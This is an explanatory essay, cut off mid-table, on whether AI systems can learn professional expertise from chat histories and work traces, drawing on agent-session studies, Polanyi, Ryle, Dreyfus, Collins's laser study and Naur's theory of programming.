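# Can Professional Expertise Be Learned from Chat Histories?

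## What the question asks

Companies store customer support chats, years of workplace messages, and logs of people instructing AI assistants and correcting their mistakes. AI developers and employers would like to use these records to build systems that can do some of the same work. Whether they can depends on how much of a professional's skill ends up in the text and how much a model can learn from it.

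Suppose an accountant who has never used the programming language Python asks an AI system for a Python script to reconcile accounts, which means comparing a company's books with its bank statement and explaining every difference. She specifies the rules the script must enforce, and at the end of the month she catches a case that it mishandles. This outline comes from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. To fill in the detail, suppose a payment was entered in the company's books on the 31st and reached the bank on the 2nd, and the script reports it as missing. The accountant types that this is only a timing difference, and that the script should carry the payment forward and check that it clears next month.

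Now a developer trains a model on that chat. The model could probably learn the rule about late payments, since the accountant wrote it down and textbooks also contain it. It's much less clear that the model would learn what made her pick out that entry from several hundred others. She may have seen the same thing at forty earlier month-ends, or know that this bank is slow. A two-day delay is innocent, but a six-week delay might mean a lost cheque or fraud, and one example does very little to show how long a delay should cause concern.

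### Expertise and the records of it

Domain expertise is the ability to do a field's work well and to judge whether work in it is right. An accountant who can't write a script but can tell that it is wrong has some of this expertise. Expertise here depends more on the task than on the person or job title, so on Anthropic's scale, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. Anthropic had its model Claude rate each user's expertise from the transcript, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The rating is possible because all of this is visible in text. But it reflects only the expertise people display in a chat, so an expert who types little may score low.

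A chat history is a stored text conversation from work, either between people or between a person and an AI system. A work trace is any record that doing a job leaves behind, including chats, code changes, keystrokes and screen recordings. *Automation’s appetite for human traces*, an essay from Reboot, argues for the wider category. People tend to document processes afterwards and incompletely, if at all, so developers may do better to get records from the software tools where the work happens. Codifiable knowledge is knowledge that a person can write down so that someone else can use it. The accountant's timing rule is codifiable, but her remark "That entry looked odd" is not, even though it may accurately describe what she thought.

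Chat histories differ a lot depending on who is talking, and conversations between people at work are probably the messiest. *CHOIR* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) describes university research labs where valuable knowledge surfaces in chat and is then lost among later messages. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested whether seven language models could estimate what individual people knew from their messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The data covered 27,188 messages written by 43 people over seven and a half years, and 27 of those people rated their own knowledge of the same topics. The best model's estimates differed from these self-ratings by about 21% on average. Having more text helped only weakly, although one participant had written 10,819 messages and another had written three. Self-ratings are an unreliable measure of knowledge, and finding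 out who knows about a subject is a smaller achievement than being able to do what that person does.

A conversation with a chatbot, a program that only answers in text, is tidier but ends before the user tries the answer. If the accountant had copied her script from a chatbot and run it on her own computer, the history would contain her request and the reply, but not the failure at month-end unless she came back and reported it.

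An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, and its logs include what it did as well as what it wrote. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source programmers who had opted in to logging. The sessions contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, which are actions such as editing a file or running a command. The logging software also links each session to the code the programmer kept and marks whether the person or the agent wrote each line. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns, so corrections like the accountant's are common. But most of the record is machine activity, and human prompts make up about 2% of the full dataset's 11.6 million logged events.

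Another collection, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), has 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two totals should not be added together. Whether a company may train on chats of any kind depends on its terms and contracts, which vary.

### Tacit, embodied, or part of the job

People who doubt that a model can learn a profession from chat histories often make several objections at once. The writer Cory Doctorow does so in *Process knowledge*, a Pluralistic essay that ends with a jab at "AI bros" who would replace skilled workers with a chatbot trained on what those workers say and write. He uses "process knowledge" to mean what workers collectively know and documentation never adequately captures. One of his examples is a fingertip feeling for how fast to reload a particular machine after it runs dry. Another is having the mobile number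 of the retired person who knows how to un-jam it, though a phone number is easy to write down.

The question involves at least three claims about expertise, any one of which can be true without the others. The first is that expertise is tacit, meaning that experts show it in what they do but do not (or, in the strong version, cannot) put it into words. The second is that it is embodied, so having it depends on having and using a particular kind of body. The third is that it is labour-based, meaning that it exists in doing and organising work, and people have it because of the position they occupy.

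Recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph, an example from the MIT economist David Autor, involves tacit knowledge alone. People do it without being able to explain how. It doesn't require a particular kind of body, since software can match faces too, and it has nothing to do with anyone's job.

Playing a tenth on the piano is a purely embodied skill. The complete instruction is to put the thumb on a C and the little finger on the E above the next C. A pianist with small hands can recite this and still not reach both keys, whether playing alone at home or with others.

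Doctorow gives a good example of labour-based knowledge, retold from a Tumblr post. A receptionist at a mental health and addiction clinic saw the near-final plans for its new building and spotted two serious faults within three seconds. She would not be able to see the waiting room from her desk, and the room with the patients' charts, which reception staff went into 20 to 30 times a day, would be five minutes' walk away behind two sets of locked doors. The chief executive and the architect did not believe her until they sat at reception and watched. She knew about these problems from doing the job, but she could easily put them into words, and spotting them took no special physical skill.

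A career dishwasher in the same essay explained his work with arithmetic. The machine takes two minutes per load, so an eight-hour shift allows at most 240 loads, and one idle minute between loads cuts that to 160. To avoid idle time, he said, a dishwasher should keep a reserve of bulky items to load whenever the small dishes run short. These anecdotes are second- or third-hand, but they are enough to show that such knowledge can exist.

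The distinction matters because each claim implies a different problem with the record. If a skill is tacit, the chat lacks an explanation of it but may contain many of its results. If a skill is embodied, the text might be complete but still useless to a system without hands. If the receptionist's knowledge is missing from the clinic's messages, the most likely reason is that nobody asked her about it.

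### Recovering expertise and reproducing it

Recovering expertise means extracting what particular experts know from records of their work, whereas reproducing it means matching their performance by any method, with or without those records.

Some organisations do want recovery. Meta (2026) describes a project in regulatory compliance, where the same types of question can come up across hundreds of product reviews. Experts need days of manual research for an assessment, and their assessments don't always agree. The company set out to codify how its own experts reason and build that reasoning into an AI agent. An outside system that answered competently but differently from those experts would not solve the consistency problem.

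It is often hard to tell which of the two has happened. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Issues resolved per hour rose by 14% on average and by 34% among novice and low-skilled workers, with minimal effect on the most experienced. The paper reports suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the practices of more able workers, which would be recovery. But an assistant that was good at answering customers, wherever it had learned that, could also help beginners most, so the productivity figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

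A model might be able to reproduce expertise that can't be recovered from chats. Reconciliation, for example, can be partly checked, because the adjusted books and the bank statement have to agree. A developer could have a model attempt thousands of reconciliations with known answers and reward the correct ones. The model might then learn to treat late payments soundly without seeing any accountant's chats, and its method might not resemble an accountant's. So the argument that no machine can do what experts can't explain is missing the premise that the expert's way is the only way.

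That premise is more plausible for some kinds of work than for others. If the right answer depends on what a certain client will accept, or on how large an error this firm is willing to ignore, there is no independent check, and a developer has to go back to the people whose judgement settles the matter. Even a complete set of rules may not be enough. Someone could write down every rule the receptionist follows and still have nothing that a painfully shy patient would approach. She mentioned such patients as a reason she needs to see the room.

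### Polanyi's paradox

*Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) restates an argument behind much of the economic interest in this question. A traditional computer program executes explicit rules very cheaply and without mistakes, but to automate a task this way, a programmer has to specify all the relevant steps, branches and exceptions. People perform many tasks well without knowing the rules they follow. A child, for example, learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without needing any physics. Autor calls this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell.

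On Autor's account, the paradox helped decide who gained from computers. Clerical and production work often followed rules that a programmer could write out, and computers took over much of it. Doctors, managers and engineers had to exercise judgement on one-off cases, and cheap information made that judgement worth more. Pay also depends on scarcity. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers, both of whom prevent collisions. Median pay in the United States is $36,370 for the guards and $137,380 for the controllers. Expertise earns money, they argue, when the goal it serves has market value and few people have the expertise. A model that made a scarce competence plentiful could therefore lower its price even if people went on doing the work. Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give ride-hailing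 as a case where the expertise disappears but the labour may remain, and accounting as the opposite case, where the supporting tasks disappear and the expertise remains.

Machine learning reopened the question because it doesn't need anyone to write out the rules. A developer supplies examples, and the system adjusts itself until it handles them well. To build a system that matches faces, a developer needs only many pairs of photographs and a record of which pairs show the same person. Autor therefore considers AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", which earlier software could not capture. In the same passage he called AI untrustworthy with facts and numbers, but that assessment is now outdated. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, scientists see the greatest progress in areas including mathematics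 and programming.

*Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues the opposite, that AI cannot use tacit knowledge until someone extracts it and puts it into words. It cites a review of 102 randomised trials of employment programmes such as job training and wage subsidies, in which differences in design and context explained about 30% of the variation in results. The commentary suggests that practitioners' unwritten skill accounts for part of the rest, but measurement error or unrecorded variables might too, as it partly concedes. The commentary also quotes ChatGPT agreeing that it cannot acquire tacit knowledge, which is weak evidence about what ChatGPT can do.

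Who is right depends on what the examples contain. If a model is trained only on people's descriptions of their work, then Brookings has a point, because the model can't learn what the descriptions leave out. If it is trained on the work itself, say ten thousand entries that accountants either queried or let pass, then the pattern of their judgement is in the data even though no one has stated it. Experiments are needed to show how much of that pattern a model can find.

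Polanyi's paradox can't settle the question, although people still use it that way. In August 2026, MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* pointed readers to a Forbes article that cited Autor's research on the paradox to explain why AI cannot mimic intuition. The paradox explains why programmers could not write intuition down as rules, but showing that it also limits systems that learn from examples takes a further argument.

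### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, determine those probabilities. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position it predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is

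loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token).

If the text reads "the payment cleared in April" and the model gave "April" a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. At 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The software calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all of them slightly to lower it, and repeats the process on more text. Nobody enters any accounting rules. The model gets better at predicting what accountants write, and some of the patterns that help it do this are patterns in accounting itself.

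Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses. According to heise online, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. Imitation learning trains the model to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation, with much the same penalty as before. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and the developer's software rewards better results. A company can also leave the parameters unchanged and give the model stored documents to read when a question comes in.

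What a model learns from the accountant's chat therefore depends on how the developer uses it. In pre-training, the chat is one more document and changes the parameters very slightly. In imitation learning, developers commonly apply the penalty only to the AI's side of a conversation. Her complaint is then context for predicting the repaired script, so the model learns to fix a script after somebody has found the fault. If the developer instead pairs her original request with the final script, the model is trained to write the script correctly the first time. If the developer has the model predict her messages, it is trained to notice that a payment dated the 31st might not reach the bank until the 2nd, which is the step that required an accountant's expertise.

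## Know-how that experts cannot put into words

Long before anyone trained a language model, philosophers and sociologists explained why experts can't fully state what they know. Most were arguing against other ideas, such as that science follows explicit rules or that a programmer could write intelligence down as a list of instructions. Even if their arguments are sound, they may not show that nobody can learn a skill from text.

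### Polanyi on clues and wholes

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, modelled all skilled knowledge on perception. When someone moves a hand in front of their eyes, its apparent size, shape and colour keep changing, yet they see a single unchanging hand. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains this by the many clues they rely on without attending to them, some at the edge of vision and some in the eye muscles and inner ear. Polanyi calls awareness of the clues "subsidiary" and awareness of the hand "focal". In tacit knowing, a person relies on the clues to attend to the whole they form.

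This is also why, in his account, experts can't report the clues. They know the clues only by relying on them to attend to something else, as Polanyi had put it four years earlier. Focusing on the clues can even spoil the performance. For example, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to go on playing.

Having the correct rule doesn't help much either. A cyclist who tilts by an angle α has to steer towards the side of the tilt, along a curve whose radius r depends on the speed v:

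r ∝ v²/α

At twice the speed, a cyclist tilting at the same angle must steer a curve with four times the radius. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. Similarly, someone who has memorised a driving manual still has to sit in the car and work out what the words refer to. Polanyi concludes that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

But the same article describes people passing on tacit knowledge. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers can't tell them what to look for, so they show them cases, and each student has to discover the pattern. Polanyi concludes that teachers never put the knowledge into words, which seems right. The example also shows that a learner can acquire it without the words, given enough cases. He thought that only a power of the mind could do this, and that no explicit procedure could.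 He did not consider training a model, which is an explicit procedure even though nobody writes down the patterns it finds.

### What experts do but cannot say

The main objection to all arguments of this kind is that a learner may be able to infer from an expert's behaviour what the expert cannot say. One of Polanyi's own examples illustrates this. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 and confirmed it in 1960.) Polanyi was interested in what these people knew and couldn't tell, but an observer with a list of the syllables and the reactions could have worked out which syllables they had learned to fear.

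Suppose an accountant queries payments through one bank when they are more than three days late, and payments through another when they are more than six days late, but has never put this into words. Anyone could find the pattern by sorting a record of each payment's bank, its delay and whether she queried it. If the record leaves out the bank, she seems inconsistent about delays of four to six days, and a learner can only estimate how often she queries them. If no payment was four to six days late, even a complete record would not show that she treats the two banks differently.

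The objection therefore holds only if the record includes whatever the expert was responding to, and enough varied cases to tell one explanation from another. In Polanyi's terms, the clues have to be in the data, even if nobody has labelled them. An accountant's clues are often in the ledger, but a radiologist's are in the image, so a model trained only on written X-ray reports would never receive them.

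### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked a view that he called intellectualism, on which an action is intelligent because the person first considers some truth or rule and then acts on it. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argues that this leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for doing it, and does so intelligently.
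2. Considering a rule is itself an act, and people can do it well or stupidly. They may pick the wrong rule, or fail to see how it applies.
3. By the first step, considering the rule intelligently requires considering a further rule about how to do that.
4. The further rule needs another, and so on, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, uses the example of an instruction manual. A reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it before the instructions can help. If that skill also came from instructions, the reader would need another skill to follow those, so at some point people must be able to do something without instructions.

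Ryle describes a strong chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. In another example, borrowed from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds a new premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and no number of extra premises will help.

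The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct the regress. An intellectualist can, for instance, reject the first step by saying that knowledge may guide an act without a separate act of considering it. Ryle's examples still make a good case that knowing the rules is different from having the skill. A model that could only quote an accounting textbook would, like the weak chess player, know the rules but lack the skill.

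Text can contain performances as well as rules, so the regress does not show that text can't teach the skill. A file of chess games, for example, can contain no maxims. A learner who practises predicting the winner's next move and becomes good at it isn't looking up a rule and then working out how to apply it. The regress isn't a special problem for machines either. A computer carries out an instruction because of how its circuits work, without consulting another instruction first.

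Ryle also comes close to making the objection from behaviour himself. He says that experts in subjects like mathematics and tactics "can only show what they know" by working with skill. He adds that people can extract principles from good practice, as Aristotle did for reasoning and Mrs Beeton for cooking. Peter Naur later built on Ryle's work to describe what programmers know.

Ryle's distinction between drill and training leads to a harder demand. Drill instills blind habits, like a circus seal's complicated tricks or an army recruit's marching. With training, a recruit learning to read maps also learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, so he can judge his own performance. A critic could say that a model trained to copy experts has only been drilled. People can test this by giving the model unfamiliar cases and seeing whether it catches its own errors.

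### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) revived the position that Ryle had attacked, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, sets out their analysis: a person knows how to do something if there is a relevant way of doing it that they know is a way for them to do it. So if a woman knows how to swim, there is a way of moving that she knows is a way for her to swim.

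This seems to help anyone who wants to train a model on text, which is full of statements that something is the case, but it raises what philosophers call the sufficiency problem. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, points out that someone could know that a certain way of moving is a way to swim, which they could learn by watching a lesson from the side of the pool, and still not know how to swim.

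Stanley and Williamson answer that the swimmer must know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning that she grasps it in a way connected with doing it. Someone at the poolside may know the same fact but think of it only as what the people in the pool are doing. Glick argues that this doesn't adequately solve the problem. Noë (2005) maintains more bluntly in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

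Whether skill is knowledge of facts matters little for learning from text. Even if Ryle is right that skill isn't a set of known facts, a learner might still acquire it from recorded examples. Stanley and Williamson argue that skill is knowledge of a fact, but on their account it requires a practical grasp that reading a statement of the fact may not provide. They classify a swimmer's skill as factual knowledge without claiming that she could write it down for a non-swimmer to use.

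More recently, researchers have asked what tacit knowledge would be in a model. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, considers it as a possible structure inside the model that causes and explains what the model does. Checking a model's answers would not be enough to show whether it has such a structure, but an employer who wants reconciliations done correctly could be satisfied without knowing whether it does.

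### The Dreyfus brothers on rules and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, divided skill acquisition into novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report for the US Air Force. The novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise. Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) describes the instructor breaking the task down into such features at the start. In accounting, a novice's rule would be "query any payment that is more than five days late".

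A table in teaching slides from the University of Michigan summarises what changes after that. At the competence stage, people begin to recognise recurring patterns in real situations. At the proficiency stage, they see the situation as a whole and judge which parts matter, but still use maxims to decide what to do. Experts respond appropriately by intuition, and at mastery the response takes hardly any mental effort. According to the original abstract, quoted in Xray Delta's *Dreyfus Model*, the learner comes to depend "less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience".

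The brothers based the model on careful descriptions of how people acquire skills, which are weaker evidence than experiments. If the model is roughly right, someone who asks an expert for rules may get rules the expert stopped using years ago. That is a serious problem for writing an expert's rules into a program, but much less of one for a system that learns from thousands of past cases, since experts themselves are supposed to have learned from concrete cases.

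Hubert Dreyfus also became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. He thought that grandmasters took in the board as a whole, whereas a computer could only search through possible moves, which multiply too fast to follow to the end of the game. Collins (2024) partly defends him in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. To everyone's surprise, a computer needed only to search a little further ahead than people could and score the positions it reached. Later systems taught themselves by playing millions of games. Dreyfus may well have been right about how grandmasters play, but he wrongly assumed that a machine had to play the same way to win, which confuses recovering expertise with reproducing it.

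He also argued that people notice what matters in a situation partly because they have bodies, with needs and with habits of moving about and handling things. A computer has none of these, so it would have to pick out the relevant facts from endless irrelevant ones.

One reply comes from Collins's research on "interactional expertise", his term for fluency in the language of a field, which people can acquire through long conversation with practitioners, without doing the work. He and his colleagues test for it with imitation games, in which members of one social group answer questions while pretending to belong to another. Collins reports that people who have immersed themselves thoroughly enough in a group's language can become indistinguishable from its members in these games, and writes that in some senses "language contains practice". A defender of Dreyfus could answer that all of these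 people had bodies to begin with. Passing as a surgeon in conversation also doesn't enable anyone to operate. The argument from the body therefore remains strong for surgery and the piano, but it's a weak reason to doubt that a model could learn bookkeeping, where the materials and results are mostly text and numbers.

### The laser that nobody built from articles

The best evidence that written accounts leave out essential know-how comes from a study of physicists. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, after keeping it secret for two years. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to by the summer of 1971. He interviewed their members in depth and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. The laser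 suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found that success went with contact:

| Who tried | Contact with a working laboratory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People using only articles, preprints and internal reports | None | Several attempts, no successes |
| Laboratories that arranged visits, telephone calls or transfers of staff | Direct | Working lasers, often after failures and further contact |
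| People taught by someone who had all the details but had never built one | Only through a go-between | Two reported attempts, both failures |

Contact did not guarantee success. A group outside the sample built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins traced involved someone temporarily moving to another laboratory. Eleven followed existing ties, and in one, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other institution.

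Secrecy explains part of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that what is published in an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor would not think to ask about some of the important details. But the builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

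Collins cautions that he chose the case to illustrate his argument, and that a new experimental field probably suits that argument unusually well. He also doesn't rule out that someone could build the laser from publications alone. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it, though the laboratory began by telephoning the authors.

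One missing detail eventually made it into print. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells how people building the laser from a circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The laser then failed because the lead to the top electrode was too long and had too much inductance, meaning that it resisted the sudden rush of current. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could do this without knowing why it helped, and physicists could put the reason in a sentence once they understood it.

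So the study shows that the literature of the time was not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. People probably passed on some of it by telephone, using only words. A record of those calls might have helped a newcomer more than the journals did, and workplace chats are more like those calls than like journal articles.

Some know-how passes between laboratories without being put into words, even in conversation. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals went on vibrating for a very long time. The standard measure of this is the quality factor, or Q, and their highest value was 400 million. Before the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked with them in Glasgow, without success. After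 he left, they took a crystal he had given them and tried suspending it in 20 different ways, before he discovered that the crystal was poor. He came back in 1999 with another one, and within about a week they had measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists five kinds of knowledge that can pass through this kind of contact. The first is a trick that people may conceal. The second is something they don't realise they need to mention, because the two sides are attending to different things. The third is easier to point at than to describe. The fourth is a habit that a visitor picks up without either side recognising its importance. The fifth is an ability, such as forming acceptable sentences, that people have without knowing how they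 do it. A chat history would miss an unrecognised habit of the hands, but a video might capture it even if nobody in the video knew that it mattered.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In a 2010 book, Collins distinguished three kinds of knowledge that Polanyi had grouped under one term. Relational tacit knowledge, according to the book's Chicago Reference page, is what people could in principle describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes both somatic and collective knowledge, since the rider has to balance and understand how other road users behave.

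Relational knowledge, such as the position of the capacitor, is missing from a record because nobody has written it down yet. Recording more conversations is an obvious remedy, though Collins and Thorne argue that science keeps producing new knowledge of this kind as fast as people explain the old. Somatic knowledge limits what people can explain, but a machine may be able to get round that limit. For example, the formula that doesn't help a cyclist could be quite useful to a computer steering a bicycle.

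Collective tacit knowledge is the kind that Collins finds truly puzzling, and his leading example is language. According to a summary from Knowledge Problem (2010), individuals only "borrow" this knowledge, because no individual decides what the language will be, and nobody can describe in detail how people acquire it. Language models have learned to write fluent English from the behaviour that people left in writing, even though these features make collective knowledge look like the best candidate for something a model can't learn from text. Collins himself writes that learning language this way "works brilliantly".

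### What Collins says about language models

More recently, Collins and Thorne have argued that physicists learn which papers to take seriously mainly by talking in small, closed groups of experts, and that language models have no access to this talk. Collins had once asked a small group of gravitational wave physicists whether they would follow up a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. The paper looked professional, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style was wrong, and the paper's hostility to relativity was a familiar sign of a crank. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from published text. But they think that judging papers by how closely they match the existing literature would also exclude every radical new idea.

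This argument is a weaker objection to chat histories than it seems. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation when the people writing them already know each other in person. A company's message archive is therefore partly a record of the closed expert talk that they say models lack. They would probably reply that a newcomer also needs the right preparation for listening to such talk. Collins thinks that even after 45 years among gravitational wave physicists, he lacked something they had, because he had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

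Collins and Thorne also tested language models on a version of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In the standard problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which contains a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried advised switching, and none mentioned that the contestant might prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers accepted raised that possibility. The researchers had rejected four other replies, two of which gave no explanation and two of which disputed the standard solution.

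The contrast is still striking, but their interpretation is harder to accept. They predict that models will soon get the puzzle right because people will have discussed it in writing, just as ChatGPT at first failed a version with glass doors and later passed it. But a model that had become better at reasoning would also get the puzzle right, so a later success would not show which explanation is correct. The results also date from April 2025, so they cannot show what current models would do. The paper also claims that models fail as soon as they meet a kind of question that nobody has discussed in writing, but this claim is out of date. A related paper, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts models' failures into 13 kinds and again traces them mainly to where the models get their information.

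Part of Collins's case still holds. A community keeps changing its standards, and its members keep up by taking part. If a firm's accountants agree over lunch to stop chasing differences of less than £20, their later decisions will show it, and a model could learn the new practice from those decisions. But a model trained on last year's records will keep flagging the small differences until someone tells it to stop or gives it newer records.

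## How expertise is organised in software work

Software is a good field for testing whether expertise belongs to a group at work, because the product is text and programmers keep unusually full records of how they made it. If those records hold most of what a team knows, a newcomer or a model could learn the team's work by reading them. The rival view is that the expertise lies mainly in how people divide the work, check each other's changes and explain things as they go. Cory Doctorow calls a similar idea "process knowledge".

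### Naur's theory of a program

The best-known argument for the rival view is Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). It holds that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which Naur calls a theory, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Naur took the word from Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it.

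Naur thinks a programmer who has the theory of a program knows more than the documents contain. She can say which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and justify the way it is written. When someone asks for a change, she can see which existing feature it resembles, and therefore where the change belongs.

His main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B had to write another for a slightly larger language and a different computer, and decided to build on A's. Group A supplied the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice, and reviewed B's proposals for the extensions. In several major cases, B had ignored facilities that were built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation, and proposed patches that would have ruined the design.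 A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

With this help, B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took it over without guidance from A. About ten years on, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible in the code, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Group B had the information but didn't see where it applied, much like Ryle's weak chess player who had memorised maxims. But B's members may not have read the documentation closely enough, and there was no second group with the same documents and more time to compare them with. Naur's account is an anecdote, from his own experience or somebody else's, and gives no numbers.

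He also says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. New programmers can take over a living theory by working closely with people who already have it, as music students do with a teacher. He writes that re-establishing a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and he would rather throw away the old code and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

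Naur's reason is that nobody can state the criteria for recognising that a new demand resembles an old feature, just as they can't for recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine. That was a good argument against rulebooks, but a model might learn where changes belong from many good and bad examples, as software has learned to match faces. "Strictly impossible" also fits badly with Naur's next claim, that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. So a new team can apparently build some theory from old code, but can't be sure it matches the original.

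### Technicians, midwives and butchers

People who write about expertise at work often cite two other accounts of how groups hold and pass on knowledge, neither about programmers. One is the anthropologist Julian Orr's study of the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. Orr and Crowfoot (1992) recall in *Design by Anecdote* that the company's official position was that a technician only needed to be able to read and use hand tools, because the service documentation would direct the work. Orr saw the technicians improvise constantly and skilfully, with the customer as well as the machine. According to Books in Progress, which summarises Orr's later book, they solved their most baffling problems by discussing them and telling each other "war stories" about similar faults. The stories gave the circumstances along with the facts, which helped listeners judge whether the facts applied to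 the machine in front of them.

Xerox later built Eureka, a database to which technicians submitted their fixes. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, compares the published accounts and argues that the database recorded the technical fixes but not how technicians improvised together, how they handled customers or the history of each machine. He doesn't deny that Eureka worked or that it saved Xerox a lot of money, so a record can be useful even when it leaves out most of a practice.

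The other account comes from the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, who described learning as "legitimate peripheral participation". The extracts in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* describe newcomers who join a community's real work at its edges and move towards full participation, picking up the skills as they become members. Lave (1991), in *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice*, gives the example of Maya girls in Yucatán who become midwives. Most have a mother or grandmother who is a midwife, and they learn in the course of daily life, with little recognisable teaching.

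Lave contrasts them with apprentice butchers in a supermarket. The manager put the apprentices on the meat-wrapping machine, where they were most useful to him. The machine was in a different room from the skilled butchers, so the apprentices couldn't watch them cut meat, even though they officially belonged to the trade. A model trained only on finished code is in a similar position. An agent that can also read rejected changes and reviewers' comments sees a bit more of how the work is done. Neither Orr nor Lave tested how much a learner could get from a full record of the work, so their studies don't show how much this would help.

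### An odd retry limit

Take an online shop whose payment system sends each card payment to a bank and, if no answer arrives in time, sends it again. It retries at most twice, although the company's other software retries five times. An agent that has to reduce the number of failed payments finds the 2 and considers changing it to a 5. The reasons for the limit are in several places:

| Where to look | What someone can learn there |
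|---|---|
| Code and tests | The system makes at most three requests per payment. A test fails if it makes a fourth, so somebody probably chose the limit on purpose. |
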